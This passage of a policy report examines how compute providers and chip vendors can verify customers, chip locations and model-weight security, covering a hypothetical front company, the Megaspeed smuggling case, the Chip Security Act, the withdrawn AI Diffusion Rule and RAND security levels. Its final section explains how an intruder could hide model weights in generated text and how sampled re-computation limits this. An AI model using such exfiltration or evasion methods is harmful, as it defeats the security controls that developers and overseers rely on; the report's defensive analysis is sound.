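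The second duty covers intermediaries and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. If a reseller holds the contract, the provider has to identify whoever directs the use of the chips. Microsoft wants checks at several points in the chain, from compute providers to the companies that build applications, because each sees different things. It also wants governments to agree on minimum standards for verifying owners, monitoring and keeping records, so that a customer refused in one country cannot simply rent in another.

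Monitoring customers after they sign up is the most ambitious part. A bank often learns more from a customer's payments than from its first check, since a launderer's papers may be in perfect order. A compute provider can similarly monitor how customers use its machines. But a company that has promised not to open its customers' files may learn little from usage records, as Microsoft found with Unit 8200.

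### Checking a company that resells capacity

Suppose a company registered in Singapore, called Lantern, asks a data centre in Malaysia for 2,000 H100s for a year. Lantern is a front for one AI developer whose parent company is in Shenzhen, but it says it will rent the chips in small lots to about 200 local start-ups. The chips come to 32 million units of processing performance, so the data centre would need a licence if it knew Lantern was a front for this developer.

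The data centre first looks Lantern up in the company register. The entry is good evidence that Lantern exists, because a government office keeps the register. The shareholders' names are only declared, because they come from Lantern's own filings.

Next the data centre asks for the beneficial owner. Lantern names a Singaporean businesswoman and sends her passport. The data centre can pay a specialist to confirm that the passport is genuine and that she is the person in the photograph, so her identity counts as audited. Her ownership is still only declared, because she may have signed a private agreement to hold the shares for somebody else. An investigator could look into her other companies and the source of her wealth. A link to Shenzhen would be strong evidence, but finding nothing would prove little.

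The money is harder to disguise. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Lantern will owe about $35 million over the year. The data centre's records show which bank account pays, but not how the money got there. A four-month-old company with hardly any capital must be getting it from someone. If the data centre requires financial statements examined by an outside accountant, they may show one very large advance from a single client. The developer could hide this by lending the money through a third company, and the accountant would then have to trace the lender too.

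Lantern then supplies a list of its 200 customers, which is only a declaration and would be easy to invent. The contract could let an auditor choose twenty names, telephone them, and match their invoices against payments into Lantern's bank account. This would expose invented start-ups but would be less likely to catch real ones that had been paid to lend their names. The auditor would need the same rights over any customers that were resellers. The 2024 proposal tried to address this problem by making American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks.

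Once the machines are running, the data centre can record the IP addresses people log in from. These addresses do not reliably show where the users are, because an engineer in Shenzhen can connect through a rented server in Singapore.

The pattern of use reveals more. If all 2,000 chips exchange data with each other day and night for six weeks, they are almost certainly working on one large job, and 200 start-ups would not produce that pattern. The data centre can measure this without reading anyone's files, and disguising it would be expensive. The readings would show that Lantern's description was false, though they would not identify the developer. But if the developer ran many copies of a finished model, the traffic might look much like that of 200 small customers.

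A check of this kind will also flag honest companies. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large customers are fronts, and a procedure catches 80% of fronts and wrongly flags 5% of the other customers. It would flag 8 fronts and about 50 honest customers, so only about one flagged customer in seven would be a front. These error rates are invented, but fronts are presumably rare, so false alarms will outnumber real ones unless the procedure is very accurate. A provider should therefore ask a flagged customer more questions before cutting it off, though with $35 million at stake, the provider may be tempted to ask too few.

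### Lu's constitutional argument

None of the steps in the Lantern case requires the data centre to read the customer's code or data. Lu argues that this is roughly the limit of what the US Constitution allows. In Lu's view, the government may require providers to report objective figures, such as the processing power a customer used or how long a training run lasted, but forcing them to open encrypted content would probably be unconstitutional.

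The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A cloud company is private, so its own inspections are not normally government searches. But if it inspects customers' data only because a law compels it, with no purpose of its own, a court may treat it as the government's agent.

The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976), people generally lose this protection for information they hand to a company. The doctrine fits usage figures well, since the provider produces them itself for billing. It does not fit encrypted files well, because a customer that keeps its own keys or uses confidential computing has taken steps to stop the provider from seeing the content. Lu adds that agreeing to a provider's terms of service amounts to consent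 only if the terms are specific and clear.

The second part concerns the First Amendment, which protects people from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. Lu thinks a duty to disclose routine figures would probably survive a legal challenge, while a duty to give subjective or burdensome assessments might not. The 2024 proposal covered both facts, such as a customer's name and means of payment, and opinions, such as whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Lu also argues that computer code is a form of expression, so a law that made providers write decryption tools would compel them to speak.

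This last claim is the most doubtful. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but still let the government regulate what the code does. A decryption tool opens files, and few people would take it as a statement of the cloud company's views. Apple made the compelled speech argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI unlocked the phone another way, and the case ended without a ruling on the argument.

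Another reply is that many of the customers at issue have no such rights. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad from an American search. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia could hardly rely on the amendment. American customers could, and an American provider would still have its own First Amendment claim.

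The case law also suggests that Lu's safe category has limits. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A law that let officials read a compute provider's customer records on demand could fail for the same reason. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring officials to use a subpoena that the provider can challenge.

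The Fourth Amendment argument seems the stronger of Lu's two, but both apply only to government. A provider that chose to inspect its customers for its own commercial reasons, and said so plainly in the contract, would face neither objection. But if officials had pressed it to inspect them, Lu's point about government agents would apply.

### Costs to small providers and to privacy

An identity check costs little compared with what a large customer spends. At $2 per chip-hour, 750 H100s cost about $13 million a year, and a $20,000 investigation would add 0.15%. A student who rents eight chips for a weekend pays about $770, less than the cost of an hour or two of a lawyer's time. This is why Egan and Heim wanted a high threshold.

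Even with a threshold, the checks burden small providers. To know whether it is near the limit, a provider has to ask even its minor customers where their parent companies are, since several may belong to the same group. It also needs screening software, trained staff and legal advice, which cost much the same for 2,000 chips as for 200,000. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would count the sites as one, and whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest. Some small providers may find it cheaper to turn away all foreign customers, who would probably go to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Microsoft therefore stands to gain from the checks it recommends, which is a reason to examine where governments set the threshold.

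Providers already know how much computing each customer uses, which is why Egan and Heim wrote that their approach needed no trade-off with privacy. But identity checks also give providers passports, share registers and lists of a customer's own clients, which they did not already have. A store of such documents would attract thieves, and a reseller's client list would be valuable to a cloud company that competes with the reseller. The provider could reduce these risks by having an outside firm examine the documents and report only the result, though it would then depend on that firm's work.

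The 2024 proposal posed a greater risk to ordinary users' anonymity than the later texts. It would have required identity checks on foreign customers of American infrastructure whatever the size of their account, and a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. A dissident who rents one small server to publish a newsletter has good reason to stay anonymous. A threshold near 750 H100s, far more computing power than a newsletter needs, would let such a person do so, provided that the data centre asked its smallest customers only for the country of their parent company.

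## What a chip vendor can check after sale: Megaspeed and location verification

A data centre can monitor how hard its tenants' machines are working because they are in its own building. A chip vendor usually no longer has the chips it sold, so it must inspect them in person or collect data from the chips themselves. NVIDIA tried in-person inspection at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had become one of its largest customers in the region. US prosecutors now allege that smugglers took servers with NVIDIA chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf.

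### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Newsday, 2026). US export controls generally allowed this business until November 2026, but moving the most advanced chips themselves to China required a licence.

NVIDIA first examined Megaspeed about three years ago, when the company applied to become a customer. Megaspeed had no reported revenue, and an apparent shell company had taken ownership of it days earlier. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that Tim Teter, NVIDIA's general counsel, told two House committees on 2 December 2026 that the review "did not find any red flags". These facts were a good reason to ask who was paying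 for the chips, though they did not prove that Megaspeed was a front, since a genuine start-up can also have no revenue and an obscure owner.

The US government began investigating possible diversion in May 2024. A year later it formally asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, as Forlini reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (2026). Indirect sales mattered because companies like Megaspeed typically buy finished systems from server makers.

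US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. NVIDIA also sent a team, and the company's two most senior witnesses disagree about what happened. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed was "unwilling" to let the team look inside some boxes. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the transcript page by page, reports Teter's account. He said the team could not finish a check at a Malaysian site because someone had told it that the Malaysian authorities were doing their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place.

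They also disagree about when NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Huang said July 2025 and Teter said October. The Commerce and Justice departments say June.

Both accounts describe an inspection that NVIDIA did not complete. The boxes may have held servers, something else, or nothing. The unfinished check was a sensible reason to stop selling to Megaspeed, but it could not establish where the chips were. When asked whether he knew of any diversion to China, Teter replied, "I don't think I know that even today".

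Megaspeed imported $787 million of NVIDIA chips after NVIDIA cut off sales to it in 2025, according to Bloomberg findings reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). A no-sell list covers only NVIDIA's own sales, so the customer can still get servers that a manufacturer or reseller already has in stock, or that someone orders under another name.

Prosecutors describe something similar. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, in a smuggling case it had opened in March against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men. It alleges that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and placed the orders through his own companies to hide who they were for. Some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to the US attorney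 quoted in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). If the allegations are true, even a perfect review of Megaspeed would have missed these orders, because they were not in its name.

These are still allegations. The Super Micro co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, is awaiting trial, and prosecutors describe Shao and another defendant as fugitives, as Scribner reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). The charges do not accuse NVIDIA. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onwards, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips then left the country. In late November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which names companies that exporters may not supply without a licence.

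NVIDIA was also a poor choice of inspector. It earns money from the customers it inspects, and its chief executive had a personal conflict. Huang has acknowledged a relationship with a Megaspeed executive from late 2024 to early 2026, a period that covers all three dates for the block. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he resigned in November 2026 under scrutiny of his ties to her, and that NVIDIA reinstated him on the day of the Entity List decision. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law, and Teter testified that he ordered the block himself. Even so, an outsider has little reason to rely on what NVIDIA says about Megaspeed, whether favorable or unfavorable. NVIDIA also kept its decision from the US government, which could have used the information.

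### What a physical inspection can show

An inspector can count the servers at a site, read their serial numbers and compare them with shipping records, usually without opening every box. If a company claims to have 1,250 servers and a tenth of them are missing or fake, an inspector who opens 30 boxes at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one that is missing or fake (1 − 0.9^30). If only 1% are, the chance falls to 26%.

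Those figures assume that the inspector chooses the boxes. If the company can put some of them off limits, it will keep the fakes there, and even a large sample will find nothing. This is why a refusal like the one Huang described matters. An honest company may also have boxed servers because it is waiting for power or floor space, but it has less reason to object to having them opened.

Smugglers may also set up fake servers to fool inspectors. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the March indictment, officials alleged that the smugglers had used false documents and "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". An inspector who only reads labels would count a dummy as real. To detect it, the inspector could switch the server on and have each chip sign a random number, which a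 dummy can't do because it has no NVIDIA key inside. This check takes longer than reading labels and needs power at the site.

Inspections also go out of date. The company could move the servers away the next morning, or drive them to its second site in time for the inspector's next visit. Inspectors can avoid being shown the same servers twice by recording serial numbers and visiting both sites on the same day. Detecting servers that are moved away after an inspection would require repeated visits, which are expensive when the sites are in several countries.

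### How location verification works

A chip with its own signing key can answer questions about its location over the internet. The method uses a landmark, a server whose position the verifier already knows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it, and sends the signature back.
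3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the chip in question.
4. The verifier works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign the reply. Each millisecond spent on signing adds 100 km to the estimated maximum distance.

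This is accurate enough for Malaysia. Many of its data centres are in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, while Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km away. A chip in Hainan would need at least 20 milliseconds to respond to a landmark in Singapore by fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300,000 km a second, so a smuggler with a private chain of radio towers could in theory cut this to 13 milliseconds. A 3-millisecond response from a chip in Johor would be too fast to have come from Hainan by either route.

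Hanoi is harder, because it is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and the signature alone might take longer.

A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, so a verifier that treated every slow reply as proof of smuggling would accuse many innocent data centres.

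Researchers have tested the timing part on ordinary computers. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye et al., 2006) combined delays from several landmarks to locate machines that were not trying to hide, with a median error below 25 km in western Europe and below 100 km in the United States. *Dude, Where's That IP?* (Gill et al., 2010) showed that a machine can mislead such systems about its location by delaying its replies. A verifier can avoid being misled by using the delay only to calculate the machine's maximum possible distance, which extra delay can only increase, but this gives a less precise location.

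The more serious attack is to copy a chip's key, which would let a smuggler use a cheap computer in Johor to answer location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. This would be slow and costly if every chip has a different key and the smuggler has to take each chip apart to get it. A firmware flaw that leaked keys through software would be much worse, since the smuggler could then copy thousands.

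### NVIDIA's opt-in software

Lawmakers pressed Teter on why NVIDIA cannot locate its chips after sale. He compared the chips to Dell laptops and to the Toyota trucks that ended up with ISIS, and said they have no "inherent tracking mechanism". The comparison fits newer chips less well, because they can already sign messages. In December 2025 an NVIDIA official told Reuters that the company's monitoring software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can. That accuracy should normally be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

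Coverage is the larger problem. The software, Fleet Intelligence, attests only newer chips, and it is opt-in, so a smuggler wouldn't install it. At present it can help honest owners prove where their chips are, but NVIDIA can't use it to find chips whose owners haven't installed it.

If NVIDIA required its customers to use the software, it could also learn from chips that didn't respond. Suppose it checked a million chips abroad every week, and 1% failed to respond each time because of repairs or network faults. About 10,000 chips would be silent in any week, and 2,000 smuggled chips would be easy to miss among them. But most of the others would respond again within a few weeks, so a batch from one customer that stayed silent for two months would stand out. NVIDIA could then send an inspector to one site instead of hundreds.

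### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill by Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, would require such checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a detailed version as an addition to a larger bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Besides a location signal, regular on-site inventories would qualify, as would periodic statements by a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips and can account for them all. The department could require exporters to report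 chips that fail a check, after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

In mid-November 2026, chip tracking was still among the proposals before the Senate. Even if Congress had passed Huizenga's text in the first week of December, the requirement might not have taken effect until December 2027. The requirement would not apply to chips in the United States, where many frontier developers train their models.

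The industry has objected on security grounds. In August 2025 David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. A customer in Malaysia or Brazil might well prefer a chip that does not send data to an American company.

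Huizenga's text partly addresses this by stating that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or a device that stops a chip working outside an approved area. The text does not forbid these, and it provides for annual reviews that could lead to stronger mechanisms, so a suspicious customer would not be entirely reassured. But signing a random number does not let anyone switch a chip off or read its data, so Reber's argument is much weaker against a location check than against a kill switch. The remaining risk is the ordinary one of running another networked program on a valuable machine.

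Cost is harder to judge. Landmarks are ordinary servers and the messages are tiny, so most of the expense would be staff to follow up on chips that don't respond. Huang and other executives also argue that plentiful exports keep other countries dependent on American technology, and extra conditions might discourage those exports. The text allows the department to waive the requirements if they would unduly burden US competitiveness and harm national security, among other conditions. It also raises the possibility that chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries, which would give vendors something in return.

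Supporters think the present system does more harm. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needs confidence that its chips "don’t end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Huizenga said the bill expands existing good practice and benefited from the industry's comments. The supporters have the better case on location checks, as long as the department keeps to the modest version. But neither side has published a trial on a large fleet of AI chips, so nobody knows how many false alarms there would be.

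### What a chip's location says about misuse

If every chip that Megaspeed bought had responded to location checks quickly enough to show it was in Malaysia, NVIDIA would have known that none had been smuggled to China. But Megaspeed's Chinese customers could still have used the chips over the internet, and the checks would not have shown whether a customer was training a shopping assistant or a model that writes malware.

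Verifying a chip's location also doesn't show what safeguards a developer has. A chip in Texas returns the same result whether the model running on it has excellent filters or none, and whether or not somebody has just copied the weights. Huizenga's text would let the department keep a record of each chip's location and its "current end-user". Landmarks could supply the location, but the department would still have only a declared name for the user.

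Location evidence still helps enforce other conditions. When a chip is in a known data centre rather than an unknown warehouse, there is an operator who can produce records, admit an auditor or cut off a tenant. A vendor should therefore follow a successful location check with questions about misuse.

### Conditions a vendor could attach

Huang testified that smuggling probably happens at the level of NVIDIA's "customer’s customer’s customer". NVIDIA could reach that far through its contracts by requiring each server maker to name the final buyer and site, and to pass the same duty on to its own customers. The final buyer could agree to keep the location software running, check the identity of its large tenants, and let an independent inspector open any box at short notice. The location replies would be attested and the inspections audited, but the list of tenants would only be declared unless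 the inspector audited that too.

Large customers want repairs, spare parts, technical help and new software versions after the sale, and NVIDIA could also make these depend on regular location replies. The threat is weaker against smugglers, who do not expect warranty service and whose chips would keep working on last year's software. Reuters reported in July 2025 that small firms in Shenzhen were already repairing banned NVIDIA chips.

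Withholding updates from a developer that failed a check could also do harm, because without NVIDIA's security fixes the developer's weights would be easier to steal. NVIDIA would do better to withhold performance improvements and technical help while still sending security fixes.

A vendor may not want strict conditions. When the US government considered licences to sell H200 chips to China, a Commerce official wanted one set of terms, and Teter collected proposed changes from the Chinese buyers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. A congressman asked him about a reported NVIDIA proposal to apply some customer screening only to purchases of $1 billion or more. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would exempt anyone buying fewer than about 33,000 chips. Teter could not recall the final threshold, but thought cloud companies might refuse terms that made them look closely at their smaller users.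 Relatively few H200s went to China before the sales stopped, and Evans reports that Teter knew of no NVIDIA checks in China on where the chips ended up.

The vendor's strongest leverage is its ability to refuse the next order. A smuggler can buy a few thousand chips through a front company, but a frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands and would struggle to hide a purchase of that size from NVIDIA or to find another supplier quickly. The threat of refusal should therefore work better on a large developer than it did on Megaspeed. To use that threat to enforce misuse safeguards, NVIDIA would need evidence about the developer's filters and security, which it cannot get from the chips' location.

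## Security of model weights as a condition of chip supply: the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It tied the supply of AI chips to the security of the data centre receiving them and set conditions for storing model weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to start complying. No data centre ever had to meet its security conditions, but they are still a useful model for a chip vendor or cloud company writing its own.

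### What an approved data centre had to do

The rule required a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for companies from 18 partner countries. Elsewhere, a data-centre company could apply to become a "validated end user" and then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The quotas in BIS (2025) made this approval valuable. In a typical country, buyers without approval would have shared about 50,000 H100s' worth of chips from 2025 to 2027. A single approved company could have accumulated up to about 320,000 in one country by 2027.

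In return, the company accepted extensive security requirements for its sites and staff. Its server rooms could have no windows. It needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. It had to vet everyone who could enter unescorted, and turn away people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also needed a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might commit theft or sabotage.

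For computer security, BIS required the data centre to meet the "High" requirements of FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving the cloud services it uses, plus nine extra controls. One of these was a test of whether intruders could get into the building. The company also had to log how people used its systems, including outside access to models.

Under the supply chain duties, the company and the chip vendor had to agree on a plan for tracking who held the chips at every stage of shipping. The company had to count the chips on arrival and report any theft or tampering within 30 days. It also had to stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment from Chinese manufacturers.

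The company had to report to BIS twice a year on its chips at each site, including any that were lost or broken. Companies approved for a single country also had to list their customers and explain how they would show that the chips had not left that country. BIS suggested timing the chips' replies to nearby servers, a method that lawmakers later wanted for Megaspeed's chips.

An applicant's initial certification was only a declaration that it would meet the conditions. Every year after that, an independent assessor had to attest that the data centre met the FedRAMP-based standard. BIS could also inspect records and sites, and could revoke approval or refuse further chips. But the yearly attestation did not cover the rule's AI-specific measures, such as its limits on how fast data could leave the building. BIS would have had to check those by sending its own inspectors or relying on the company's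 records.

### Conditions on storing weights

The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. It covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the threshold would have risen as published models improved. Companies from outside the partner countries would have needed a licence to receive these weights, and BIS intended to refuse most requests. An approved data centre in a partner country could store controlled weights. An approved data centre elsewhere could store them only if a partner-country company owned or ran the site and the site met the main security duties. No approved data centre could store them in China or another embargoed country.

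To protect the weights themselves, the company had to keep them on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to review every interface with direct or indirect access to the weights, work out how much data each one needed to send, and limit it to that amount. If the weights could still be sent out through an interface within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API that it had reviewed for ways of extracting the model.

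An American developer that trained and stored its model in the United States did not need approval, so these duties would not have covered many of the most valuable weights. A private provider could apply the same requirements to domestic customers.

### The withdrawal and what followed

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The main security duties would not have applied until January 2026.

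BIS issued three documents the same day, covering the use of advanced chips to train AI models, the diversion of chips, and China's own advanced chips (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the new guidance gave companies more to investigate but allowed cooperation with countries that the old rule would have restricted. The guidance set no standard for protecting weights.

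Baker McKenzie noted that BIS planned a formal notice of the rescission and a replacement rule, but gave no date or content. On 5 June 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a private copy of the federal code, still included the heading of the security guidelines, so BIS had apparently stopped enforcing the rule without removing it from the code. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers who rents the chips and does not restore the duties to secure model weights.

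The government has since set security conditions case by case. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Outsiders can judge conditions more easily in a published rule than in a private licence.

### RAND's five security levels

BIS set one security standard for every approved data centre. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, proposed five, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to sending soldiers to seize the building. It estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and found that eight were probably feasible only for state-backed hackers.

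| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs; login with a second proof of identity; a professional data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers and never on laptops; physical login keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Separate machines for weights; access only through software that resists copying; an elite outside team that tries to break in |
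| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing; no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks for work on the weights; special hardware that runs the model without exposing them |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a contract because SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

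A provider that required "SL3" would have to name the specific measures in the contract and say who decides whether the company has met them. RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and two honest experts could disagree about whether a company had reached a given level. Work on a formal standard has begun for the highest level, SL5, and the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026. In a proposal published by IFP, a Washington think tank, RAND's researchers called for a national effort to reach SL5.

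### Who could check each measure

A cloud company can check the measures in its own building and network. Its records show who entered the server room, whether other customers share the machines, and how much data left the network. If the developer uses confidential computing, the chips can attest that it is switched on.

Other measures are in software the developer controls, so the provider would need an outside auditor to examine them. The auditor could list every account that can reach the weights and ask why each person needs access. With the developer's permission, a tester could use an ordinary researcher's account to try to copy the weights. This would be better evidence than a written policy, though a failed attempt would show only that one tester did not find a way to copy them in the time allowed.

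The hardest measures to verify concern the developer's own staff. An auditor can confirm that a company screens employees and watches for unusual behaviour, but not that it would notice one who broke no rules until the theft. Copies of the weights are also hard to track once they leave the servers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. A cloud company might see such a copy leave its network but would not know how many more the researcher made.

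### What a standard audit tests

Many cloud customers already ask their suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The supplier describes its system and chooses controls to meet a set of general criteria, and an accounting firm tests those controls. The fuller version, type 2, covers whether they worked over a period of months.

The accountants usually test a sample. They might pick 25 of the 400 employees who left in a year and check that the company closed their accounts on time. If the company left the accounts of 8 of the 400 open, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. Sampling is good enough to expose general sloppiness, but it can miss the one open account a thief needs.

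FedRAMP is more demanding, because the government sets the controls and assessors must try to break in. Some of its controls would help protect weights. In its guidance, FedRAMP asks for "irrefutable evidence" of who added, changed, deleted, approved, sent or received data, which an investigator would want after a theft.

Both audits cover only the system that the supplier puts in scope. FedRAMP's certification rules require a provider to identify the information resources to be assessed, and the scheme exists to protect government data. A developer could therefore pass an audit of the service it sells to agencies while leaving out a research cluster that holds the same weights. BIS partly closed this gap in 2025 by requiring data centres to treat advanced weights as highly sensitive information under the standard. A private provider should do the same and require the audit to cover every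 place where the developer keeps a full copy of the weights.

Neither audit assigns a RAND security level (SL). A company with a clean SOC 2 report could still be at SL1, because the audit does not have to include the elite break-in team of SL3 or the hardware limits of SL4.

### What developers say about their security

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which included more than 100 security controls. Under its policy, these protections mainly targeted attackers outside government and did not cover sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop such insiders, so the two levels are not equivalent despite their similar names. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended RAND levels from 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do, but a provider cannot tell from these recommendations what level Google has reached.

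The speaker in *Security* said that the companies' actual security levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered a personal estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI have SOC 2 reports, but those cannot establish the levels. A provider that wanted to rely on a developer's claim would have to commission its own assessment.

Companies have spent heavily on insider programmes and computer security, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. But a condition on weight security would not prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, because this requires no access to the weights. It would also not stop know-how from leaking. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some valuable techniques.

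### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a large model take up far more space than the answers it writes. A company can exploit this by capping how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. The time a thief needs is at least:

time = size of the weights ÷ rate of outgoing data

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. Over a fast connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes, probably before the security team had read the first alert. If the model's answers to all its users total 4 megabytes a second and the company caps outgoing data at that rate, the same copy would take 250,000 seconds, or about three days, even if the thief used the entire connection and users received no answers. Users would complain long before then. A thief who used only 1% of the capped traffic would need about 290 days.

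Under BIS's six-month test, a one-terabyte model could have an ordinary interface only if it sent less than about 63 kilobytes a second. The service in the example sends about sixty times that, so it would have needed the narrow, reviewed API, as would any popular model.

The cap has to apply to the whole service. If ten sites each send 0.4 megabytes a second, a thief who controls one site needs a month to take the weights, but one who controls all ten can take a tenth from each in three days. The calculation should also use the smallest useful copy of the model, since a compressed version takes less time to transfer.

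A cloud company is well placed to enforce a cap on outgoing data because it already measures the traffic on its network. But the cap would need exceptions, because a developer has to send the full weights to each new data centre where it offers the model, and it also makes backups. Each of these transfers looks just like a theft of the same size. The provider could require two named people at the developer to approve every large transfer in advance, and block any that goes to an address not on an agreed list. Someone would still have to check that the listed addresses belong to the developer. A cap would also barely slow the theft of a model that generates video, because such a model sends out so much data in normal use.

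An intruder with enough control over the machine can also change limits set in software, which is why RAND puts limits built into hardware at SL4. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced early controls on how fast data can leave the environments where it keeps weights. It did not publish the rate, so a provider would have to measure it or take Anthropic's word for it.

### Catching weights hidden in answers

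A cap must still let the model's answers through, and an intruder who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in them. The text would read normally, while an accomplice posing as a user collected the pieces. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to limit this kind of theft.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a recorded starting value, the seed. Anyone with the weights, prompt and seed can therefore repeat the choice. In the proposed system, a separate, isolated server repeats the choices for a random sample of answers and looks for tokens that an honest server would have been unlikely to pick. The same comparison can help show whether a company is running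 the model it promised.

Honest servers do not match perfectly. AI chips add numbers in different orders depending on how busy they are, and rounding makes (a + b) + c come out slightly different from a + (b + c). When two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change the winner. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left the next token uncertain only about 2% of the time. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed has to hide data within that uncertainty:

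hidden bits per token ≤ log₂(number of tokens the checker would accept)

At each position in an answer, the intruder can hide one bit if the checker would accept either of two tokens, and nothing if it would accept only one. A 500-token answer with ten such near-ties can therefore hide at most 10 bits. If the intruder could choose any token from a vocabulary of 150,000, the same answer could hide about 8,600 bits.

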